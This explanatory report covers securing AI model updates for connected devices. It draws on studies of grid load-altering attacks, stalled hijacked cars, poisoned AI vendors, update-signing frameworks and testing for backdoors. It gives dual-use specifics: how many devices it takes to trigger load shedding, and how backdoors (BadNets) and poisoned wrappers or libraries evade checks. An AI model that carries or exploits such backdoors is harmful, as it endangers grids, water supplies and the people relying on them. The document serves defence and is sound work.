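Engineers can do this most precisely for electricity. A grid stores very little energy, so generators have to match demand from second to second. When demand jumps or a power station goes offline, the spinning generators slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America). Automatic controls then draw on the *reserve*, the power stations and batteries kept ready to respond within seconds. If the reserve is too small, the frequency keeps falling until relays cut off blocks of customers, a step called *load shedding*. Without load shedding, generators would disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid could lose power.

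On 9 August 2019, a large wind farm and a gas power station in Britain failed almost simultaneously after a lightning strike. Many small generators also disconnected, some in reaction to the lightning and more as the grid's frequency fell, according to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the British energy regulator. The grid operator was holding 1,000 megawatts (MW) of reserve, but the initial event removed about 2,100 MW of generation, according to the UK government's *GB POWER SYSTEM* (2019). When the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, relays cut off about 973 MW of demand, disconnecting over a million customers. The system was back to normal within 45 minutes.

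A defender can work backwards with the same arithmetic to limit the size of an *update group*, the set of devices that could receive one bad version together. Suppose the grid operator holds 1,000 MW of reserve, and a company's water heaters draw 5 kilowatts (kW) each. Since 1,000 MW is 1,000,000 kW, the reserve can cover 1,000,000 ÷ 5 = 200,000 heaters switching on at once, so no update group should exceed 200,000 heaters.

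Several things could make the safe number smaller:

- The reserve exists to cover ordinary breakdowns, and a group of 200,000 would leave nothing for a power station that failed in the same minute. Keeping half the reserve free would lower the cap to 100,000.
- A home battery that switches from charging at 5 kW to discharging at 5 kW changes the balance by 10 kW, so it counts as two devices.
- Two groups that depend on the same signing key or administrator account are really one group.
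- Five companies could each respect the cap and together control five times the reserve. Only a grid operator or regulator is in a position to add them up.

Simulations suggest that the cap is about right for Britain. In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) used the British grid operator's public model, with a total demand of about 40,000 MW. They added sudden load near London until the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, which took 1,027 MW, or about 205,000 devices of 5 kW each. With 500 MW of fast-acting batteries on the grid, it took 1,541 MW, or about 308,000 devices. Without the batteries, the frequency took more than a minute and a half to fall that far, so operators of a real grid might have had time to find some extra power.

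The much larger grid of continental Europe can absorb more. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an analysis that found an attacker would need to control 2 to 3.5 times as much power as the grid's fast reserve to lower the frequency by 1 hertz, the point at which load shedding begins there. With the 2026 reserve, that is 6,900 to 12,100 MW, or roughly 1.4 to 2.4 million devices of 5 kW each.

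### The dispute over hijacked appliances

Researchers have disagreed about what happens when an attack exceeds the reserve. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) imagined an attacker who controlled many internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and could switch them all on or off at once. A compromised update channel would give an attacker the same control.

In one simulation, a 30% jump in demand made every generator disconnect. In another, based on the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a rise of only 1% overloaded some power lines. As each line shut down, its current moved to others and overloaded them too, until 263 lines had failed and 86% of demand had lost power. The attacker would have needed to control about 210,000 air conditioners, equal to 1.5% of the number of Polish households.

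In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) repeated such attacks on a detailed model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 *buses*, the junctions where lines, generators and customers meet. Their model included the relays that shed load, disconnect generators and shut down overloaded lines, with the delays of the real equipment. It also tracked how each action changed the conditions for the next.

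| Sudden change in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Up 1% | Polish grid: 86% of demand loses power | No protective equipment has to act |
| Up 10% | – | Relays cut off 5% of demand; no wider collapse |
| Up 30% | Small test grid: all generators disconnect | Relays cut off up to 25% of demand; parts of the grid drift to different frequencies |
| Down 30% | – | A quarter of generation disconnects; the rest of the grid stabilises |

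Attacks with similar percentages can require very different numbers of devices, depending on the size of the grid. The 30% attack in *BlackIoT* was on a standard test network with only nine buses, where 90,000 air conditioners were enough. A 30% attack on the regional grid would take about 24 million.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies model protective equipment. When Huang and colleagues increased demand by 15% on the nine-bus network without load shedding, all the generators disconnected within seconds. With load shedding, relays cut off 15% of demand and every generator stayed on. They also noted that the Polish simulation removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity, although real lines can carry an overload for some time.

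They also found the Polish result surprising because grid operators must follow the *N-1 rule*, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single large component. To meet it, the Texas operator keeps about 2,700 MW in reserve, while 1% of the state's peak demand is only about 700 MW. A grid that collapses after a 1% rise in demand therefore probably does not meet the rule, or the model of it contains a mistake.

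Huang and colleagues make a good case that a healthy grid would avoid total collapse, which could take days to repair. But their mildest damaging attack still cut off 5% of demand, about 4,100 MW, or four times what Britain lost in 2019. Another attack, in which the attacker raised demand and then cut it sharply, came closer to serious trouble, with the frequency settling near 61.7 hertz. Generators on that grid disconnect immediately at 61.8 hertz and after 30 seconds above 61.6, so a longer simulation might have shown some of them going offline.

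An attacker could also repeat the attack until relays have no more customers they can cut off. Huang and colleagues estimated that this would take at least five rounds, and each round would also disconnect some of the devices the attacker controls.

Their results depend on every relay working as designed and on the hijacked devices being spread evenly across the grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) disputes the reassuring conclusion, arguing that an attacker who knows the grid and its current state can do more than one who switches everything blindly. That concern applies strongly to a compromised manufacturer, whose records may show where every device is and what it is doing.

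### When location matters more than the total

*Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (Kuroptev, Steinke and Karangelos, 2026) shows how much the location of compromised car chargers could matter. The study simulated an attack in Germany, using the official register of public chargers and a reconstruction of the country's high-voltage grid. It limited the attacker to a net change of 600 MW, roughly Germany's share of the fast reserve, so the frequency would stay safe. The simulated attacker raised charging in some places and lowered it in others, which pushed extra current through particular lines.

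An attacker who controlled two charging companies could overload 2 to 4 lines or transformers, depending on the weather and demand. An attacker who controlled ten could overload 6 to 12. The N-1 rule only requires a grid to withstand the loss of one line or transformer.

The researchers then split each large company's chargers into separately controlled segments. With no more than 50 MW in a segment, even an attacker who broke into ten segments could overload only one line or transformer. At 5 kW per device, 50 MW is 10,000 devices, a twentieth of the earlier cap of 200,000. The country's 20 largest charging companies would need 86 segments in total, only 16 more than under the researchers' more complicated, computer-optimised plan. The segments would need to have no shared weakness that let an intruder into several at once.

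The study is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that 70% of charging capacity is in use, that every connected car can feed power back into the grid, and that the attacker knows the grid perfectly. It also counts a line as overloaded at 5% above its normal limit, whereas the relays in Huang and colleagues' model start to act only at twice the limit. The German results therefore show when operators would have to step in, and do not predict a blackout. Still, a cap based on the reserve alone is an upper limit, and a grid operator may have good reason to ask for smaller groups where lines are already full.

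The inverters that connect solar panels to the grid are a more immediate concern, because their makers already have remote access to so many of them. In *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a report for the European solar industry association SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV estimated that seven manufacturers could each remotely change more than 10,000 MW of generating capacity in Europe. DNV based the estimate on shipments between 2015 and 2023 and assumed that 70% of inverters are online.

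That is within the range of 6,900 to 12,100 MW that could trigger load shedding on the continental grid. An attacker would usually control much less, because a maker's inverters never all produce full power at once and produce nothing at night. The case to plan for might be a sunny spring afternoon, when solar output is high and demand is low.

SolarPower Europe reports that the European grid is "quite resilient" to a sudden loss of generation. When two French nuclear units totaling 2,660 MW stopped in 2023, the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz. DNV was more worried about voltage. Inverters can be set to raise or lower the local voltage, and if many switched back and forth together, the swings might cause nearby power stations to disconnect. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025) notes that voltage attacks often cause only local instability,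 while frequency attacks can spread widely. Both sources could be right if a local voltage swing disconnects enough generation to disturb the frequency.

Euronews (2025) reported a much lower danger level from the same study, saying that an attack on 3,000 MW could have serious implications for the European grid. The grid lost only slightly less than that in 2023 with little trouble, so DNV probably assumed a different kind of attack or a grid already under strain. Outsiders cannot check this because DNV's scenarios and detailed results are in a confidential appendix.

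### Stalled cars in Manhattan

Roads have no reserve that control systems can call on within seconds, but traffic can use spare lanes to get around stopped cars. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) examines how many cars would have to stop at the same moment to block the others.

On a two-lane road, two stalled cars in different lanes form a barrier if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because a third car cannot steer between them. On a one-kilometre stretch, the chance that a given pair forms a barrier is about 2.8%. If six cars stall in each lane, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, so the chance of at least one barrier is 1 − 0.9722³⁶, or about 64%. The chance is about 22% with three cars per lane and about 98% with twelve, so a modest increase in the number of stalled cars can close a road that would otherwise only be slow.

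The researchers confirmed that a general version of this formula matched their traffic simulations, then applied it to the street map of Manhattan. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, or roughly 30% of the vehicles on the road in medium traffic, the street network broke into separate pieces, and many junctions lost access to hospitals and fire stations. Each of the four largest carmakers accounted for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. The researchers estimated that disabling one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the network, and disabling two makers' cars a more than 95% chance. If 20 separate networks each served 5% of the connected cars, an attack on one of them would have a less than 10% chance of breaking up the street network.

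These figures assume that the affected cars stop where they are and that nobody moves them. Cars that pulled over first would block far fewer roads. The researchers also had no real event to compare these figures with, since New York rarely has more than about 30 traffic accidents at once.

Today's robotaxi fleets are too small to divide a city in this way. Waymo's 4,000 or so cars are spread over several cities. In the simulation, 2,500 stalled cars left Manhattan's road network largely intact, but in one run they blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. A robotaxi company should therefore estimate the effect on the district where its cars are most concentrated, as well as on the whole city.

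### An AI supplier and its banks

The simulations of grids and roads mostly stop at the first service to fail. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) models how damage spreads further, in a hypothetical system of 60 AI vendors and 220 banks that use them for tasks such as detecting fraud and deciding on loans. An attacker compromises one vendor, for example with a poisoned update. The banks that depend on it gradually work less well, and once a bank is impaired enough, it passes losses to the banks that have lent to it.

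On average, an attack that started at one of the most critical vendors impaired 128 banks at its peak, and about eight failed. An attack on ten minor vendors together impaired only about 27. When vendors took twice as long to fix the problem, the average number of impaired banks rose from 128 to 152, and losses rose by about 45%.

Leytes warns that none of the numbers are forecasts, and much of the result depends on one assumption. In the model, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance at each step of infecting each vendor that shares a customer with it. Most vendors share customers with dozens of others, so the attack typically spreads to 43 of the 60 vendors. In reality, a shared customer rarely gives one supplier a route into another, although some attacks, such as NotPetya, have spread between companies. The comparison between one large vendor and ten small ones is probably more reliable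 than the loss estimates.

The pump company can likewise trace how a failure would spread to other services. A hospital without water may have to close operating theatres, and a power station without cooling water may have to shut down. If that power station also supplies the pumps, its shutdown could stop more of them.

### What people would do in the meantime

In nearly all of these simulations, nobody intervenes once the attack begins. Grid operators do not change which power stations are running, drivers do not push stalled cars aside, and financial regulators do not support a failing bank. Real losses could therefore be smaller. *Protecting the grid against MAD attacks*, a follow-up to the work on hijacked appliances, describes ways to run generators so that a sudden attack would not overload any line, or to check in advance that operators could clear an overload quickly.

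Responses can also interfere with one another. The companies that run long-distance power lines and those that run local networks may respond separately to the same attack, and *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) notes that the interaction between their responses changes both the damage and how easily operators can see what is happening.

Both problems occurred in the British power cut of 2019. Two local network companies reconnected customers before the national operator told them to, which could have endangered the recovery, according to Ofgem. Around the time relays cut off 973 MW of demand, about 600 MW of small generators also disconnected, which would have cancelled out much of the benefit. A model that assumed perfect load shedding would have left this out.

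It would also have missed the trains. UKERC's *What happened on August 9th* describes how power converters on two types of train in south-east England shut down when the frequency dropped. A shared setting on the trains caused this second common-cause failure. Some trains were stranded, and the disruption spread to more than 500 services, even though the grid recovered in under an hour.

The pump company should therefore make one estimate in which nobody responds and another based on how quickly its customers' staff have responded in drills. The first is the safer basis for limiting the size of an update group, and the second shows which towns need help soonest. If an operator needs three hours to reach the pumps and start running them by hand, a town with eight hours of water in its tank may have no interruption, while a town with one hour's supply will run dry.

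## Securing the update from the developer to the device

Small update groups limit the damage a bad update can do. The pump company also needs to stop an intruder from slipping one in somewhere between its training computers and its customers' 10,000 controllers. The work falls into five steps:

1. Limit who can build a release. An engineer who can change the training code or data should not be able to start a release alone.
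2. Record where every part of the release came from.
3. Keep the signing keys away from the build system and the update server, and give different keys different powers.
4. Require several people to approve each release, each with a separate key.
5. Make every controller check the package itself and refuse to install it if any check fails.

The order of these steps matters because later steps preserve whatever earlier ones produce, including any malicious changes. Several careful people can approve a package that an intruder altered during the build, and SolarWinds used its own key to sign updates that intruders had altered.

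### Building a release and recording its parts

Some of the people who could tamper with a model work for its developer. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an insider attack at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which dismissed an intern in 2024 for sabotaging an AI project. One resentful employee can do much less damage if two engineers have to agree before a release build starts and nobody can log in to the build computer while the build runs.

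CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication. If the company signed only at publication, an insider could swap the model beforehand and the company would sign the substitute. Each signature can carry a claim. The simplest is that a file has a particular hash. A *provenance* claim adds the process and inputs that produced the file, and a property claim might give the model's score on a test. Every claim includes the identity of whoever made it, so the company can decide whose claims to accept.

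Software makers already have formats for such records. A *software bill of materials* lists a product's components, in-toto records who carried out each step in making the product and how, and SLSA is a set of requirements for protecting those steps, as Gan and Ghodsi explain. For a pump model, the record would include the hashes of the training data, the published model the company started from, the versions of its software libraries, and the settings it used to compress the trained model.

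A provenance record is only a signed statement, and an engineer could sign a false one. The build system should therefore generate the record automatically, and a separate system should sign it with a key that engineers cannot reach. An intruder would then have to take over both systems to hide a change.

### How a signature works

Signing uses a pair of keys. The company keeps the *private key* secret and puts the matching *public key* into every controller at the factory. The private key creates signatures, whereas the public key can only check them, so someone who takes a controller apart finds nothing to sign with. A release then goes through these steps:

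1. The company's software lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the manifest with the private key. Changing even one weight would give a completely different hash.
2. The controller downloads everything and uses the public key to check that the signature fits the manifest.
3. The controller computes the hashes again from the files it received and compares them with the manifest. If a file differs, is missing or does not appear in the list, the controller keeps its current version.

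The controller must also check who signed the update, because anyone can make a valid signature with their own key. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of the company's Granite language models, tells them to specify the exact IBM identity they expect. Someone also has to turn the check on, and none of the attacked Polish wind and solar farms had done so.

If the pump company used only one signing key, a thief who copied it could sign any update and all 10,000 controllers would accept it. The company would have to replace the public key in each one to end the threat.

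### Dividing the power to approve

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for update systems that limits what an attacker can do with any one stolen key. It divides signing among four *roles*. TUF's *Roles and metadata* describes a role as a person, group or program with its own keys and its own file to sign. The last column of the table below follows from how the files refer to one another.

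| Role | What it signs | Where its keys usually are | What a thief could do with enough of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The hash of the current Snapshot file | On the update server, because it signs often | Hide new releases for a while |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current file lists | On the server or offline | With the Timestamp keys too, combine lists that never belonged together |
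| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the update files | Offline | With the Timestamp and Snapshot keys too, approve a malicious file |
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline, with several people | Replace all the other keys |

A controller checking for an update first downloads the small Timestamp file. If that points to a new Snapshot, the controller downloads the Snapshot, then the list of files, and finally the model, verifying each against the one before. An intruder who takes over the update server gets the Timestamp keys but cannot approve a new model, because the Targets keys are not on that server.

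The intruder could still send old files that carry genuine signatures. The Update Framework's (TUF) *Security* calls one version of this a *freeze attack*, in which the intruder keeps sending the latest files the device has already seen, so the device never learns of a security fix. TUF counters this by putting an expiry date in every signed list. The deployment advice for Uptane, TUF's vehicle version, suggests an expiry time of about a day for the Timestamp file and a year for Root.

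Expiry dates only work if the device's clock is correct. Uptane advises against relying on GPS for the time, since attackers often fake its civilian signals. The pump company should also ensure that an expired list blocks only new installations, so that a pumping station that loses its internet connection for a week keeps running the model it has.

In a *rollback attack*, the intruder offers devices an older version with a known flaw. To prevent this, each device stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. An intruder might exploit this rule by publishing a very high version number, so that devices would reject every later genuine update as old. Under Uptane, when the company replaces the keys for the Timestamp and Snapshot roles, devices delete their stored files for those roles so that the numbering can start again.

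Version checks also block legitimate rollbacks. If version 42 of the pump model is faulty, the controllers will reject a package numbered 41. The company has to reissue the version 41 files as version 43, with new approvals. It should prepare that package before releasing version 42 and know how to reach the people who hold the keys at any hour.

### Two servers that must agree

Cars are harder to update than laptops. One car contains many small computers from different suppliers, and two cars of the same model may need different files. The maker therefore needs an automated server to work out what each car should install, but that server must keep its signing keys online, which exposes them to intruders.

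Uptane, which adapts TUF for vehicles, solves this with two *repositories*, which are servers that hold files and signed lists. The *Image repository* stores the approved software. People sign its main list with offline keys, perhaps every two weeks or monthly. The *Director repository* runs automatically and tells each car which approved files to install. Both repositories have the four TUF roles.

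The car's main computer gets the time from a trusted source, then checks the lists from the Director and then those from the Image repository. It continues only if both sets of lists give the same size and hash for the file. They should also agree on the type of hardware the file is for and on a *release counter*, a number that must not go down from one version to the next. The computer then downloads the file and checks its hash.

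An intruder who controls only the Director cannot make such a car install a file that the Image repository has not approved. The counter rules out older files, and the hardware type rules out files for the wrong part. The intruder could still withhold updates or choose approved files that do not work together. Someone who controls only the Image repository's server could delete files but could not approve new ones without the offline keys.

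Even control of both servers is not enough to install malicious software if the offline keys are safe. According to Uptane, an attacker who also has a supplier's key could install malicious software on the parts that supplier provides. That is still serious, but it affects far less than the whole car.

Uptane has two weaknesses on cheap devices. Small computers that can check only one signature may skip the Image repository and trust the Director alone. An intruder with the Director's Targets key and access to the car's internal network could then send them malicious software. They also have no fully secure way to cancel a stolen key. The pump company should choose a processor that can do the full check, even if it costs slightly more.

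The other weak point is the company's own administration. Uptane assumes that an attacker will not take over both repositories, but an attacker could do so with a single administrator password if it opens both.

Uptane could also protect other connected devices, and it allows more than two repositories. A large water utility might run its own repository, so that its pumps would install only updates that both the utility and the pumps' maker had approved. The utility could then block bad updates, but it could also delay urgent security fixes if nobody there was available to approve them.

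### How much several approvals help

Suppose the pump company gives three people a signing key each and its controllers accept a release signed by any two. If an attacker has a 0.05 chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.007. With a single key it would be 0.05, so the second approval makes a forged release about seven times less likely.

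If all three keys are stored on one server that an attacker has a 0.05 chance of breaking into, the chance of a forgery goes back to 0.05. Uptane makes the same point about its Director, whose automated roles may as well use one key each, because an attacker who takes over the server can use every key on it.

Real arrangements fall in between. The three people may carry the same brand of security key, or one assistant may have set up all three keys. The beta factor used earlier for pumps also applies to shared weaknesses like these. If a shared weakness has a 1% chance of exposing all the keys, the chance of a forgery is about 1.7%, and more than half of that comes from the shared weakness.

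Requiring all three signatures would cut the chance of forgery to about one in 8,000, but then one lost key would stop every release, including a repair. If each key has a 5% chance of being unavailable on a given night, the company would be unable to sign an update on 14% of nights. If any two of the three signatures were enough, that would fall to 0.7%.

For the powerful Root role, Uptane suggests requiring signatures from five of eight keys, each held by a different administrator. If each key has the same 5% chance of being stolen, an attacker would get at least five about once in 65,000 attempts. For the Image repository's Targets role, Uptane suggests requiring three of four keys.

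These figures account for theft but not for approvers being deceived. If the approvers all look at the same screen and an intruder controls what it displays, they will all approve the same malicious package. Each approver should compute the package's hash on a separate computer and compare it with the hash in the build record.

### Replacing stolen keys

If a thief steals fewer Root keys than are needed to sign a Root file, the company can issue a new file that cancels the stolen keys and names replacements. A device accepts the new file only if it has enough signatures from the old Root keys and enough from the new ones. This lets the device verify the new keys using keys it already trusts. If the thief has enough Root keys to sign alone, the company must deliver a new Root file by some other route, according to The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

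After a serious key theft, Uptane recommends restoring the repositories from an offline backup and updating the affected vehicles by hand, for example at a dealership. Without special security hardware, a maker cannot be sure that a compromised device is carrying out the repair it receives. For the pump company, one technician visiting five sites a day would need 2,000 working days to reach every controller, which is a good reason to spend money on key storage beforehand.

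### Signing AI models

TUF and Uptane protect a package on its way to the device, whatever it contains. AI developers also need to protect models earlier, as files pass between training computers, hubs and the companies that build on the models. A model may consist of many files, and signing each one separately makes it easy for a user to combine files that do not belong together.

The current standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in the bundle and has one signature over the whole list. The format works with ordinary keys and certificates, and with Sigstore, a service that gives a signer a short-lived certificate after a login. With Sigstore there is no long-lived key to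 steal, but the signer has to protect the login account.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025, according to CoSAI. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing data and models, that signs models automatically as users upload them. Automatic signing will probably lead more people to use signatures, but it protects a model only once it is uploaded. If an intruder took over a developer's account, the platform would sign the intruder's file.

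Signing completely removes the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, as CoSAI argues, but only for users who check the signature and know whose it should be. A hub could also keep offering an old model with a genuine signature, because an OMS file lists hashes but doesn't show whether a newer version exists. The pump company would therefore do best to use OMS until the model is packaged, and TUF or Uptane from there to the pump. It should sign the model again after compressing it, because compression changes every file that holds weights.

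### Checking a model each time it loads

Checking the model file at installation does not protect against later tampering with the stored file, so CoSAI advises checking it again just before loading the model into memory. This takes time with a large model. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights.

The Sentry system hashes the model on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it. Ordinary hashing goes through a file from beginning to end, whereas Sentry splits the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of them at once, and combines the results in pairs until one hash is left. Sentry's fastest version was 11 to 269 times faster than the ordinary processor on the five models tested. At 269 times the speed, a 26-second check would take about a tenth of a second. Signing the result took about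 9 milliseconds, and hashing GPT2-XL needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory.

The highest figure is for SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors run slowly. For the more common SHA-256, which many processors have special circuits for, the speedup on the same GPU was at most 30 times. The GPU was also compared with a program that hashed one block at a time, and a program that used all the cores of an ordinary processor would narrow the gap.

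Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and Gan and Ghodsi tested no model larger than GPT2-XL. They also assume that the computer doing the check is secure. An intruder who controls that computer could skip the check. Sentry might suit a robotaxi with a large model and a powerful GPU. A pump controller hardly needs it, because the ordinary processor could hash a 20-megabyte model in less than a tenth of a second. Even a chip 50 times slower could do it in a few seconds at each restart.

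### Why the signature must cover the whole bundle

An attacker can change what an AI system produces without touching its weights. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) did this by altering a settings file and the *wrapper*, the code that prepares a model's input and processes its output. Neither file looked suspicious by itself. Across five recent language and vision models, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. It still appeared in 75% to 82% when the developers had signed the weights but not the wrapper and settings. Signing all three together blocks the attack, because any change to the wrapper or settings then breaks the signature.

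The test changes were harmless, such as adding a banner to the text. The models controlled no equipment, but the wrapper around a pump model does a similar job, converting raw sensor readings into pressures for the model and the model's output into a motor speed. An error in either conversion could slow every pump without any change to the trained weights.

In the other experiment, *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random-number generator used by image-making models. The program then reproduced the attacker's chosen picture exactly in all 100 trials. The model file was identical to the official one, so checking its signature would not have revealed the change. The changed code was in a supporting library, which many companies would not consider part of the model.

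You and colleagues call the attack inherently undetectable, by which they mean that checks on the model and its inputs and outputs can't detect it. Comparing the installed library with a signed list could still reveal a replaced file. They propose a hardware random number generator based on quantum physics, which stopped the attack in their tests. It would not protect against other altered libraries, though, and an intruder who can change the code around the model could probably also change the code that reads the generator. Many control models use no random numbers when they run, so the broader lesson about libraries is more relevant to them.

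The pump company's manifest should therefore cover the weights, the settings, the code that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs, the libraries that run the model, the operating limits and the installation script. NVIDIA signs weights, configuration files and tokenizers (which split text into pieces for a language model) as one unit. A device maker also has to sign the rest of the software on the device.

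### What a signature cannot show

A genuine signature shows who approved the files, but not that the model is harmless. If someone poisoned the training data to plant a backdoor, every controller would still accept the signed model. Uptane's scope explicitly excludes attacks on the build system and malware inside a trusted package.

CoSAI notes that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness. A company can attach signed test results to a model, and a controller could refuse any model without them. This would stop someone from releasing an untested model by mistake or under pressure, but it wouldn't catch problems that the tests miss.

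### How long the mathematics will last

Signatures also depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Uptane leaves the choice of scheme to the maker and mentions RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 as examples. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and the other two depend on a problem about elliptic curves. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. A large enough quantum computer could solve both quickly, and a new algorithm might let ordinary computers do so too.

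Such an advance would let an attacker work out private keys from the public keys in the controllers. Requiring two of three signatures would not help if all three used the same scheme. A more cautious design requires signatures under two different schemes, one of which could be a scheme NIST standardised in 2024 to resist quantum computers.

The Root role can introduce keys of a new type, but only to devices whose software can already check them. A pump with a fifteen-year service life should therefore leave the factory with support for at least two signature schemes. The company should also review the state of cryptography regularly, because a scheme that was secure when it designed the pump may become insecure while the pump is still in use.

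### Legal duties

For road vehicles, the main rules are in UN Regulation 156, which came into force in January 2021. The European Union has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A vehicle maker needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its update management system. The maker must protect updates against tampering and assess before each release whether the update affects safety. If an update fails, the vehicle must restore the previous software version or go into a safe state. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, which seems broad enough to include an AI model's weights.

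The regulation did not govern Waymo's school-bus update because the United States does not apply it. US makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts through recalls after a defect appears.

Most other connected products sold in the EU, including pump controllers, come under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act will require makers to protect programs and settings from unauthorised changes, distribute updates securely and keep a software bill of materials. It also calls for automatic security updates by default where suitable, but users must be able to opt out or postpone them. A water utility would probably want to use that option, at least until other sites had tried the new version.

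These requirements apply in full from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* timeline. The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The pump company would almost certainly have to report an intruder in its release system. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the duty covers products already on the market.

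The reports go to national computer-emergency teams through a single platform. According to the European Commission, the team that receives a report must normally pass it on to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, but it may delay in exceptional cases.

Apart from its reporting rules, the Act applies to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The maker must keep reporting problems after it stops supporting a product, but it does not have to search old products for them. A pump sold in 2026 could therefore run into the 2040s without having to meet the Act's standards for secure updates. An update that changed the pump's model from advising the operator to controlling the motor might count as a substantial modification, so the company should take legal advice before sending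 one.

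## Testing an update for hidden behaviour

A signature can't show that a model is harmless, so the pump company also has to test each new version before release. Tests are much worse at exposing a backdoor than at exposing ordinary mistakes, because they probably don't include the backdoor's *trigger*, the condition that sets it off.

The best-known early example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (2017). Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained an image classifier to recognise American traffic signs, but to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The classifier misread more than 90% of the stop signs with stickers. On signs without stickers, it did about as well as a classifier with no backdoor, so a tester using only ordinary photographs would have approved it. The backdoor partly survived when the researchers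 retrained the model on Swedish signs.

An attacker can make hidden behaviour depend on a condition that almost never occurs in normal use, then create that condition on the day of the attack. Nobody chooses the conditions that trigger an ordinary bug, so they may come up in normal use. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, appeared only in certain encounters, but school buses are common enough that more driving would eventually have revealed it.

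### Five kinds of test

The pump company would normally start with quick, cheap tests and move on to slower and more realistic ones.

| Test | How it works | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Engineers rerun a fixed set of cases that earlier versions handled correctly | Abilities that the new version has lost | Situations that nobody has added to the set |
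| Simulation | The model controls simulated pumps and pipes for thousands of simulated days | Bad reactions to rare events, and errors that build up over hours | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | A real controller runs the final package while a computer sends it artificial sensor signals | Faults caused by compression, a slow processor, the installation script or a mix-up of units | Rare situations, because these tests run at real speed on a few controllers |
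| Shadow mode | The new model receives live readings in the field, while the old model still sets the pump's speed | Disagreements between the two models in real towns | The effects of the new model's own decisions, and conditions that don't occur during the trial |
| Backdoor scan | Software searches the weights or the model's responses for signs of a trigger | Simple triggers of the kinds its designers expected | Complex or unfamiliar triggers |

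If 100 controllers run the new model silently in shadow mode for two weeks and each makes one decision a minute, engineers can compare about two million decisions with those of the old model. But all of these decisions come from the same two weeks of weather, so engineers can learn little from a March trial about how the model will behave in July.

A model can react only to its inputs. If the pump model receives pressure and flow readings but no date, an attacker can't make its weights respond to a particular date. The code around the model could still read the clock, so the hardware-in-the-loop tests should include runs with the controller's clock set forward, ideally through the whole period the company expects to use that version.

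An insider who knows the tests can design a change that passes them. The company should therefore keep some test cases on a separate system that the people who train and package the model cannot read, and replace those cases from time to time.

### What 100,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the new model passes all 100,000 randomly chosen tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^100,000. This chance equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.00003, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.003%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same answer.

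At an error rate of 0.003%, 10,000 controllers that each make one decision a minute would make 432 wrong decisions a day out of 14.4 million. To show with the same confidence that the fleet makes fewer than one wrong decision a day, the company would need about 43 million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use and be independent of each other, so sixty readings from the same pump in the same hour would count as far fewer than sixty tests.

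None of this limits the risk from a trigger that the tests never contain. If a trigger appears in a share q of possible tests, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random tests is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A backdoor might respond only to one exact sequence of four pressure readings and four flow readings, each with 1,000 possible values. There are 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴, such sequences. For a 95% chance of including the trigger, the company would need about 3 × 10²⁴ random tests, which would take 95 billion years at a million tests a second.

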